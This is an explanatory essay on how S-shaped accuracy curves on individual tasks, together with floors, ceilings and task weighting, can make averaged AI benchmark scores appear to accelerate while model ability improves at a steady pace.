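# How S-shaped task curves can make average benchmark scores appear to accelerate

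## Scores, ability and what counts as acceleration

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers test successive models on the same benchmark and plot the scores by release date. These plots are among the main evidence about how quickly AI is improving. Sometimes a plot steepens. The best score might rise by four points one year, seven the next and eleven the year after. A reader would naturally conclude that AI systems are improving at a growing rate.

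That conclusion may be right, but the plot alone does not establish it. Accuracy on a task usually stays near its lower limit while models are much too weak for the task, climbs quickly once the task is within their reach, and levels off near its upper limit when they have nearly mastered it. The average of many such tasks can gain more points every year while the models improve at a steady pace, because more of the tasks are in their quick phase at once. Such steepening is an apparent acceleration, whereas in a real acceleration the models' ability itself grows at a rising rate.

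### Benchmarks, tasks and scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and treated each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the answer key. About four fifths of the benchmarks in the review use exact matching at least in part.

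The problems in a benchmark are a sample of the many its makers could have used, and makers often choose what is readily available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their problems entirely from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Their example is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Those questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers. The mix of easy and hard problems also depends on such choices, so it may not cover the range of difficulty evenly.

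A model's *accuracy* is the share of its attempts that are correct. Here, a *task* is one question, or a batch of questions so alike that a single accuracy describes them all. An *aggregate score* is a weighted average of accuracies over many tasks. If a model has an accuracy of 90% on one task and 30% on another, equal weights give a score of 60%, while weighting the first task three times as heavily as the second gives 75%.

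Most headline benchmark numbers are aggregates. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an average over some 16,000 questions, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Analysts sometimes average again across whole benchmarks, as OpenAI did when it presented its GPT-3 language model in 2020.

### The floor and the ceiling

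A model that knows nothing can still get some answers right by guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on average on questions with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions. The score a model can get by guessing is called the *floor*. Bean and colleagues found that 40.0% of benchmarks include multiple-choice questions and 18.5% use nothing else. When a model has to write out the answer, the floor is usually close to zero. A model can also score higher than random guessing by always giving the most common answer. If seven answers in ten are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. Finnveden (2020) therefore allowed for both the most common answer and random guessing when he calculated the floors in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

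The *ceiling* is the highest accuracy that the faults of a task permit. Some answer keys contain mistakes, and some questions are so ambiguous that two good answers exist and only one gets the mark. Suppose the key is wrong for five questions in a hundred. A model that answers every question correctly will then score 95%. (A model that scored 99% would have to be reproducing the mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the key in training, and that is hardly evidence of greater ability.)

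Floors are easy to calculate, but ceilings are much harder, and Finnveden had to estimate his. Where he had a figure for human performance, he set the maximum about five points above it. For translation quality, he chose a number he described as somewhat arbitrary.

With both limits in hand, an analyst can put different tasks on a common footing by subtracting the floor from the raw accuracy and dividing by the distance between floor and ceiling:

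rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a task has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw accuracy of 60% rescales to 0.5, halfway between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this correction to one of its benchmarks and sets scores below the floor to zero. The correction makes tasks comparable, but a rescaled score still cannot meaningfully go below 0 or above 1, and it still flattens as it approaches either limit.

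Models quickly reach the upper limits of benchmark scores. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, with higher rates among the older ones. Its index measures how tightly the top five models' scores cluster relative to the uncertainty in those scores, and uses the best score so far in place of the unknown ceiling. A benchmark on which the leading models are all stuck at 40% can therefore rate as highly saturated. So the finding is good evidence that many benchmarks no longer separate the best models, but weaker evidence about how many have reached a true ceiling.

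### The ability behind the score

*Ability* is the underlying quantity that a score is supposed to reflect. The difference between the two is clearest at the ends of the range. Epoch AI observes that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is substantially more capable. They add that the later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an easy test of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

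Equal scores need not mean equal ability, so equal gains in score need not mean equal gains in ability. The argument about apparent acceleration depends on this second point.

The point is older than AI benchmarks. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relation between a person's test score and the trait the test draws on depends on how difficult the items are and how they correlate with one another. He warned that this relation "is not a simple one". A year earlier, Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, had noted that the peculiarities of a test's items may sharply affect the shape of the distribution of scores in a group. If the same people take a different test, their scores may bunch up or spread out in a different place. With AI, the examinees are successive models, so the same distortion appears as a bend in the curve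 of scores over time.

Ho and colleagues treat ability as one number, a simplification they acknowledge is false. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted from a single number on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The simplification is still useful, because predictions from a single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, on average, across benchmarks with more than 25 results.

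### What goes on the horizontal axis

Nobody can observe ability directly, so a plot needs a stand-in for it. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Analysts nearly always take its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase counts as an equal step. Finnveden explains that this is the natural choice because a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in compute, meaning that each tenfold increase multiplies the error by about the same factor. Ho and colleagues add some evidence from benchmarks. Their estimates of model capability appear to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although their method doesn't assume this relation.

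The other common axis is calendar time, because release dates are public, developers often don't publish compute figures, and forecasters mostly want dates. If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the two axes differ only in their units.

However, plotting scores against time also includes effects that plotting them against compute leaves out. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year (the three model families used for the estimate give results ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold). A score that curves upward over time could therefore reflect faster spending on compute, faster progress in algorithms, or the test itself.

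### Fast and accelerating

Progress is *fast* if the gain per step is large, and *accelerating* if the gains grow from step to step. Scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 in successive years show fast progress without acceleration, since every gain is 20 points. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 7 show slow progress that is accelerating, since the gains are 1, 2 and 3 points. People often confuse the two, partly because a year of unusually large gains feels like acceleration even when the previous year's gains were just as large.

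Whether something accelerates also depends on the scale, so a claim of acceleration is incomplete unless it states the scale. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a time horizon for models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. If the horizon doubles every year, from one hour to two, four and then eight, the yearly gains grow when measured in hours but are constant on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI uses the logarithmic scale when it looks for acceleration in these data, so only a shortening of the doubling time counts as a speed-up.

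On an invented benchmark, the best model of each year scores 10%, 14%, 21%, 32% and 48%. The gains are 4, 7, 11 and 16 points, so the score is accelerating, but ability may not be. The table gives two accounts of how ability could have changed to produce these scores. The unit of ability is arbitrary.

| Step | Gain in score (points) | First account: ability gained | First account: points per unit of ability | Second account: ability gained | Second account: points per unit of ability |
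|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Year 2 to 3 | 7 | 1.75 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Year 3 to 4 | 11 | 2.75 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Year 4 to 5 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

On the first account, the test is equally sensitive at every level of ability, with each unit worth four points. The models improve faster over time, gaining four times as much ability in the last year as in the first. On the second account, the models gain exactly one unit of ability every year, but the test becomes more sensitive as they improve because the number of tasks within their reach grows from few to many.

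Both accounts fit the scores perfectly, and would still fit if the series were twice as long. The gain in score equals the ability gained multiplied by the points that each unit of ability brings, and the yearly scores determine only the product. Mixtures also fit, with ability speeding up a little and changes in the test's sensitivity accounting for the rest of the acceleration. To choose among these explanations, an analyst needs information about the test itself or results from other tests.

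### Where the concern arose

GPT-3 prompted much of the early discussion. OpenAI had reported benchmark results for eight models of increasing size, and Finnveden used them to project how larger models would perform, expecting scores to follow some sort of S-curve. In an appendix, he showed that the average across all the benchmarks turned sharply upward at the largest models. Much of that upturn came from arithmetic, where performance was flat for the smaller models and then rose steeply. The arithmetic category also had ten benchmarks, compared with an average of about 4.5 per category. When Finnveden averaged the same results with equal weight for each category, the acceleration was much less sharp.

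In May 2022 the forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* started a debate about whether a task that improves a lot between a small model and a medium one will improve a lot again between the medium model and a large one. The post compared each task's gain up to a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with its gain from there to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion, and found no correlation. For Google's PaLM models, the earlier gains explained about 4% of the variation in the later ones.

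Several commenters thought this unsurprising. They argued that each task follows a roughly S-shaped curve that starts to climb at its own model size, so a task can stay flat across one jump and rise sharply across the next. Others blamed noise, or the use of percentages, which compress differences near 0 and 100. The post's author repeated the analysis for Gopher using logits, which stretch out those ends of the scale, and the correlation was still zero. This suggests that the percentage scale doesn't explain everything. It is weaker evidence against the S-curve explanation, because the smaller models scored at about chance level on MMLU, one of the two collections of tasks involved, and converting scores to logits doesn't remove noise.

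By 2025 the worry was explicitly about acceleration. In some scenarios, AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement, and people who take these scenarios seriously want to notice the change early. Ho and colleagues cautioned that benchmark saturation "in quick succession" may be a somewhat misleading sign of this change, because an observer can't tell from scores alone how quickly each benchmark passes from low scores to high ones or how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another. If several are of similar difficulty, steadily improving AI models will saturate them at around the same time. To address this, the paper used a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale.

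Researchers still disagree about whether AI capabilities are accelerating. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration, relative to a straight-line trend from 2023, on three of four measures and no sign of it on the fourth. A paper at a machine-learning conference the same year, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and concluded that the curve had already stopped steepening.

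## Why accuracy on a single task follows an S-shape

Accuracy has to level off at the floor and at the ceiling, but it could jump from one to the other, climb in stages, or rise and fall irregularly in between. There are three arguments for expecting a single smooth S. The first is based on treating a question as a threshold that ability has to clear, the second on the steady fall of training loss, and the third on treating an answer as a chain of steps that must all succeed.

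### A threshold and some luck

Suppose a question has difficulty b and a model has ability x on the same scale. If nothing else mattered, the model would fail whenever x was below b and succeed whenever x was above it, so accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% at b. But models don't perform identically on every attempt. They usually choose their words partly at random, and the questions in a batch differ slightly in wording and content. Let u stand for this variation, positive when things happen to go well and negative when they go badly. The model answers correctly when

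x + u > b, or equivalently u > b − x

If u is spread symmetrically around zero, the chance of this equals the chance that u is less than x − b. A model far below the difficulty needs a rare stroke of luck, and a model far above it fails only through rare misfortune. In between, a small gain in ability turns many near misses into successes. Any bell-shaped spread of u therefore produces an S. If u follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, accuracy is

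p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

where e is the constant 2.718… and the slope k is larger the narrower the spread of u. With k = 1, a model three units below the difficulty scores 5%, one unit below 27%, level with it 50%, one unit above 73%, and three units above 95%. A normal spread gives almost the same curve (once rescaled to match, the two never differ by a full percentage point), and the logistic has the simpler formula.

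This curve is the core of item response theory, the branch of test statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models, using the version with a separate difficulty and slope for each question. An older version, the Rasch model, gives all questions the same slope. For multiple-choice questions, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a version with a guessing floor c:

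p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

With four options and c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 62.5%, halfway between the floor and 100%.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts fix both by convention. For a single task, they can also stretch and squeeze the scale until any smoothly rising accuracy curve becomes logistic. The claim that accuracy follows a logistic curve is therefore meaningful only if the same scale has to serve many tasks, or if the horizontal axis is something researchers can measure independently.

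### From training loss to accuracy

Training loss is one such measurable quantity. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that came next). Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute. If accuracy depends on loss in a regular way, a forecaster can predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss.

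Meta used this two-step method for Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple describe it in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Meta first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy. The general form is

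accuracy = floor + range / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and the range is the distance from floor to ceiling. The floor shifts the sigmoid upwards and the range scales it. Later work has kept the method. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for instance, used a two-step prediction to compare training data across more than 500 models.

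An invented example shows how the two steps combine. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. With a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at a loss of 1.28 and k = 5, accuracy rises from 3% to 17%, 50%, 78% and 91%. The S is lopsided because equal increases in log compute bring smaller and smaller falls in loss. Accuracy is 3 points above the floor two tenfold increases before the midpoint, but still 9 points below the ceiling two tenfold increases after it.

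*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls a logistic (S-shaped) link from loss to accuracy reasonable for values that move between chance and a saturation level. This argument relies only on those limits and doesn't identify a mechanism that would produce the curve. The paper also criticises scaling laws that use such a link for "high bias and low expressivity", meaning they are too rigid to fit the data.

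Multiple-choice questions offer part of a mechanism. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one log-probability r and the wrong one log-probability w. The right option's share of their combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−(r − w))), which is a logistic function of the gap r − w. The loss on the correct answer, however, depends only on r. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options, so it picks the right answer. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it picks the wrong answer even though its loss on the correct answer is lower.

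Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each question's score rose with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation again. Accuracy therefore follows a sigmoid in loss only if the wrong answers lose probability in an orderly way, and for many individual questions they don't.

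### Steps that must all succeed

Some answers have several parts, and exact matching gives credit only if every part is right. If a model gets each of L steps right with probability q, and the steps are independent, its accuracy is q^L. For ten steps:

| Reliability per step (q) | Accuracy on the whole answer (q^10) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The first 80 points of reliability earn 11 points of accuracy, and the last 20 earn the other 89.

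On its own, q^L only ever gets steeper as q rises. The curve flattens at the top because q approaches 1 more and more slowly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, illustrate this by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. Then q = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α negative and c a constant, and

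accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

The effect of length is easy to see if the loss per step halves with each tenfold increase in model size, starting from 0.8:

| Model size | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× | 100,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 step | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy, 8 steps | 0.2% | 4% | 20% | 45% | 67% | 82% |

The eight-step row is the one-step row moved three columns to the right. Requiring more steps therefore shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Someone who tested only the four smallest models would see steady progress on the one-step task, but on the eight-step task they would see an ability that seemed to appear suddenly.

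Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they find that the approximation reproduces the observed pattern. When errors cluster in certain problems, accuracy can be far from what the formula predicts. A model that gets every step right on nine problems in ten and every step wrong on the tenth is right on 90% of steps. It also scores 90% on ten-step problems, while the formula predicts 35%. Clustered errors bring the curve for long answers closer to the curve for short ones.

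### Are sudden abilities produced by the metric?

The several-steps argument became central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which large models have but small models lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. In an early example, OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that arithmetic accuracy jumped significantly between the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion.

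Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The researchers had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact match showed a jump in performance, but counting how many tokens of each answer needed correcting showed smooth improvement on the same outputs. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance on exact match, at levels too low for the original tests to detect. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models. A network classified single handwritten digits steadily better as it grew, but it appeared to gain a sudden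 ability when success required getting a whole set of digits right.

There are serious objections to the idea that all-or-nothing scoring causes the abrupt rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) examined three tasks in which models write out an answer, and found the same abrupt rise under metrics that give partial credit. Partial credit can also be misleading. If the correct sum is 1,342, an answer of 9,342 has only one wrong digit but is off by 8,000.

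*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the smooth metrics proposed for multiple-choice questions. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. If a question has four options and each is equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model knows anything about the questions. According to that paper, some abilities appear only once the training loss falls below a threshold, even when they are measured with continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that the choice of metric does not explain the jumps on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and one about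 the periodic table.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote that some emergent abilities may be genuine, and that the best metric depends on what people want. For example, a nearly correct sum is useless to someone who needs a correct one. The 2024 study of multiple-choice benchmarks, which all three co-wrote, also found that switching to the Brier score did not make performance predictable again.

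The case that metrics exaggerate suddenness seems to me strong for long exact answers and weaker for multiple choice.

 

The dispute matters less for benchmark averages than it might appear, because both camps accept that accuracy on these tasks stays low over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs. They disagree about whether something underlying accuracy improves smoothly while accuracy stays low.

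### How well the curves fit

The most systematic test comes from Krajewski and colleagues. They trained models in 130 runs, with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks that ranged from science questions to programming. On ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, gains grew at low compute and shrank at high compute. To capture this S-shape, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a direct law from compute C to accuracy Q, after correcting for guessing:

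−ln Q = A / C^α

This has the same form as the several-steps formula above, with compute in place of parameters. The researchers fitted it on smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.96% of the true accuracy, compared with 6.35% for the two-step method with a logistic link. Both methods assume an S-shaped curve, so the result supports one S-shaped curve over another. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to mistakes in the loss forecast, which the second step amplifies.

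A separate breakdown of the direct law over all twelve benchmarks gives a larger average error of 4.7%, ranging from 0.55% on SciQ, a science test, to 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test. The fits left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because those results were noisy. The fits are therefore better evidence about the rise in accuracy than about the flat stretch before it.

Other recent fits vary in quality. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a sigmoid from loss to accuracy for each of 17 tasks and averaged them. For a larger model, this predicted a score of 0.3837 on the full collection, close to the observed 0.3865, although errors on single tasks can cancel in an average. In an example from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a sigmoid fitted to accuracy against the logarithm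 of training steps had a typical error of 7 percentage points. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found, without relying on a particular formula, that results from all training runs of models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each task, which rose steadily as the loss improved. This supports using loss as the horizontal axis, at least for small models.

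Developers often keep loss and compute figures private, so comparisons across model families need a different axis. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) derived a few general capabilities from the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks. Within each family, the main capability rose almost in a straight line with log compute (R², the share of variation that the line explains, was above 0.9). They then modelled accuracy on harder tasks as a sigmoid of these capabilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Yet their method treats scores on the eight standard benchmarks as straight-line functions of the same capabilities. The two assumptions are compatible because the middle of a sigmoid is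 nearly straight. For the same reason, data from the middle are not enough to distinguish a sigmoid from a line.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) developed *Sloth*, a scaling law based on latent skills such as reasoning, and tested it on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. By default, it relates skills to accuracy through a sigmoid with a floor for guessing, but it can also learn the curve from the data, requiring only that it rise between the lower and upper limits. They consider a fixed sigmoid one of the assumptions that made earlier methods too restrictive.

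Most of this evidence is limited because it concerns whole benchmarks. Accuracy on a benchmark with hundreds of questions can follow a smooth S-curve even if the answer to each question changes abruptly from wrong to right, as long as the changes happen at different points. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that the trend depends on a benchmark's mix of questions, and leave open whether their law reflects that mix or a gradual decline in errors. They also cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4, in which accuracy on individual programming problems sometimes fell as models grew, even though the overall trend was smooth.

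### Curves that fall, stall or break

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for irregular cases among 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found that only 18, or 39%, improved in a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy fell, changed direction, fluctuated noisily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

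Lourie and colleagues tested for straight lines, so the 39% is not the share of tasks that follow an S-curve. A sigmoid describes the breakthrough tasks better than a line does, and some tasks without a trend may have been on a flat part of their curve. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a clearer trend in another group that covered a wider range of losses. The tasks on which accuracy fell or changed direction are real exceptions, though even these can depend on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy went up and down in one study but rose cleanly in another that used different models and a different number of answer options.

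The earlier two-option example suggests how a larger model can do worse. If a tempting wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one, accuracy falls, and it recovers only if the model later learns to tell them apart. With that recovery, the accuracy curve is U-shaped, or it rises, dips and rises again.

Other curves stall, either at chance level or near the top. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, accuracy on programming and mathematics stayed at chance level at every amount of compute they tried, because the training data contained too little of what those tasks needed. General question answering still improved. For curves that stall near the top, the researchers offer a version of their law with a ceiling below 100%.

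A curve can also have several breaks. If a task mixes easier questions with much harder ones, accuracy may rise, level off and rise again. Krajewski and colleagues found that a more flexible formula with one break predicted better than their simple law on six of the twelve benchmarks and worse on the other six. The single ability scale is also a simplification. Item response theory assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every question, but *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular question.

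When models go from failing a task to mastering it, accuracy almost has to follow some kind of S, since it must rise from the floor and later level off near the ceiling. For common benchmarks and models trained in a consistent way, the evidence also supports a single smooth climb. The exact logistic form is mostly a convenience. A logistic curve is symmetric, but neither the loss argument nor the several-steps argument implies symmetry when accuracy is plotted against log compute, and an asymmetric curve gave better forecasts in the Apple study. For single questions, there is little evidence of an S-shape, and exceptions are common.

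Average scores can appear to accelerate when accuracy on individual tasks stays low for a while and then climbs faster, even if the curves are not perfectly logistic. This pattern follows from all three arguments. The precise shape matters more for estimating how long the speed-up lasts and where it ends.

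## Where a single S-curve speeds up and where it slows

Accuracy on a single task can appear to accelerate even when ability rises steadily. If accuracy follows an S-curve, its gains grow along the lower part of the curve and shrink along the upper part. For a logistic curve with ability on the horizontal axis, the change happens when accuracy is halfway between its floor and ceiling. Plotting accuracy against a different quantity can move that point.

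### Speed and acceleration

For a task with no guessing and no faulty questions, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

The speed of the climb, written p′, is the accuracy gained per unit of ability. Differentiating gives

p′ = k e^(−k(x − b)) / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))²

Since 1 − p equals e^(−k(x − b)) / (1 + e^(−k(x − b))), the right-hand side is just k times p times 1 − p:

p′ = k p (1 − p)

Accuracy rises at a rate proportional to the share of answers the model gets right multiplied by the share it gets wrong. That product is about 0.02 at 2% accuracy, 0.25 at 50%, and about 0.02 again at 98%. Accuracy rises fastest at 50%, where near misses are most common. The rate there is 25k percentage points per unit of ability, where k is the steepness of the curve.

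Acceleration, written p″, is the rate at which the speed itself changes. Differentiating again gives

p″ = k p′ (1 − 2p) = k² p (1 − p)(1 − 2p)

*Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (2025), which uses the same curve to model gene networks, also derives this formula. Every factor except 1 − 2p is positive, so that factor determines the sign. The curve accelerates below 50%, decelerates above 50%, and does neither at exactly 50%.

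An S-curve is steepest at about 50% accuracy. Its acceleration fades as accuracy approaches that level, and the climb slows beyond it. People often describe the middle of the curve as the part that accelerates. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) says that a sigmoid "accelerates sharply through a mid-range of efficient scaling".

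Acceleration and deceleration peak where the derivative of the acceleration is zero, which requires 1 − 6p + 6p² = 0. Acceleration peaks at p = (3 − √3)/6, or about 21%, and deceleration at p = (3 + √3)/6, or about 79%. Korkmaz, Oda and Başustaoğlu (2018) derived the same two points in *A Study Over Determination of Asymptotic Deceleration and Absolute Acceleration Points* for a curve they fitted to the heights of eucalyptus trees. The two points lie about 1.32/k units of ability below and above the midpoint. A larger k brings them closer together on the ability scale but leaves the percentages unchanged. Doubling k doubles the top speed and quadruples the peak acceleration.

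Korkmaz and colleagues also mark a point at about 9%. They consider acceleration very slow before this point and say actual growth starts after it. The point is best read as a convention, because acceleration has already reached 71% of its peak by then, although it is increasing fastest there.

### One task in equal steps

The table shows one task at equally spaced levels of ability, with k = 1. The left column gives the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which on this curve equals k(x − b) and so rises steadily with ability. The right column shows what accuracy would be if every step multiplied it by the same factor as the first step, about 2.64.

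| Logit | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Exponential through the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | – | 1.8% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 12.5% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 33.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 87.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | over 100% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | over 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | over 100% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | over 100% |

If each row is a year, someone with only the first five years of data would see the yearly score gain grow almost eightfold, from 2.9 to 23.1 points, even though ability grew by the same amount each year. Over the next four years, the gains shrink in the reverse order while ability keeps growing at the same pace.

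Real test dates rarely line up this neatly with the midpoint, so yearly gains can keep growing after the curve has begun to slow. Suppose researchers test models at logits of −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2. The accuracies are about 8%, 27%, 62% and 88%, so the gains are about 19, 35 and 26 points. The gain at the third test is larger than the one before it, although the model has already passed 50%, because each gain reflects the average slope over the whole interval between tests, and this interval includes the steepest part of the curve.

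### The nearly exponential start

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so p′ ≈ kp. Because p then grows roughly in proportion to its own size, its growth is approximately exponential. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) calls the factor corresponding to 1 − p the damping term. It has little effect at the start and dominates after the midpoint.

This term has little effect on the early scores in the table. At a logit of −2, the exponential is only 0.6 points above the logistic curve. On a test with 500 independent questions, a score of 12% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that result can't distinguish the two curves. At the next step the gap is a noticeable 6 points, or about three standard errors. By then accuracy is 27%, and the task has passed its point of strongest acceleration. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because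 the first two scores are also noisy. With 500 questions, the standard error at 1.8% is about a third of the score.

Even in this early phase, proportional growth slows. Dividing the speed by the accuracy gives p′/p = k(1 − p), which falls as accuracy rises. In the table, accuracy multiplies by 2.64, then 2.51, 2.26 and 1.86. Accuracy therefore accelerates only in percentage points, and a plot of its logarithm would bend downward throughout.

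In the threshold argument, the curve starts exponentially because luck is assumed to follow a logistic distribution, whose tail thins out exponentially. With a normal distribution, the start would not be exponential. An exponential start is therefore not enough to infer a self-reinforcing process. Cases in an epidemic grow exponentially because infected people infect others, but answering some questions correctly doesn't cause a model to answer more of them correctly.

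### Floors, ceilings and lopsided curves

With a floor c and a ceiling d, the curve becomes

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

and its acceleration is

p″ = k² (p − c)(d − p)(c + d − 2p) / (d − c)²

With a floor of c and a ceiling of d, the sign of the acceleration depends on c + d − 2p, so the point where the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing moves to (c + d)/2, halfway between floor and ceiling. Acceleration is strongest 21% of the way from floor to ceiling, and deceleration is strongest 79% of the way up.

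| Type of test | Strongest acceleration | Turning point | Strongest deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, no faulty questions | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| Four options, no faulty questions | 41% | 62.5% | 84% |
| Four options, ceiling of 95% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Yes or no, no faulty questions | 61% | 75% | 89% |

Whether progress on a task is speeding up or slowing at a given raw score therefore depends on the answer format. At 55%, progress on a task with written answers is already slowing, while progress on a four-option task is still speeding up. At 65%, progress on the four-option task is slowing too, and progress on a yes-or-no task is not far past the point where it accelerates most.

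A floor also makes early gains harder to detect. On a four-option test, the first three gains in the one-task table shrink to 2.2, 5.4 and 11.2 points, because only 75 points separate the floor from the ceiling. If the test has 500 questions, the score of a model that guesses at random has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which could easily hide the first gain.

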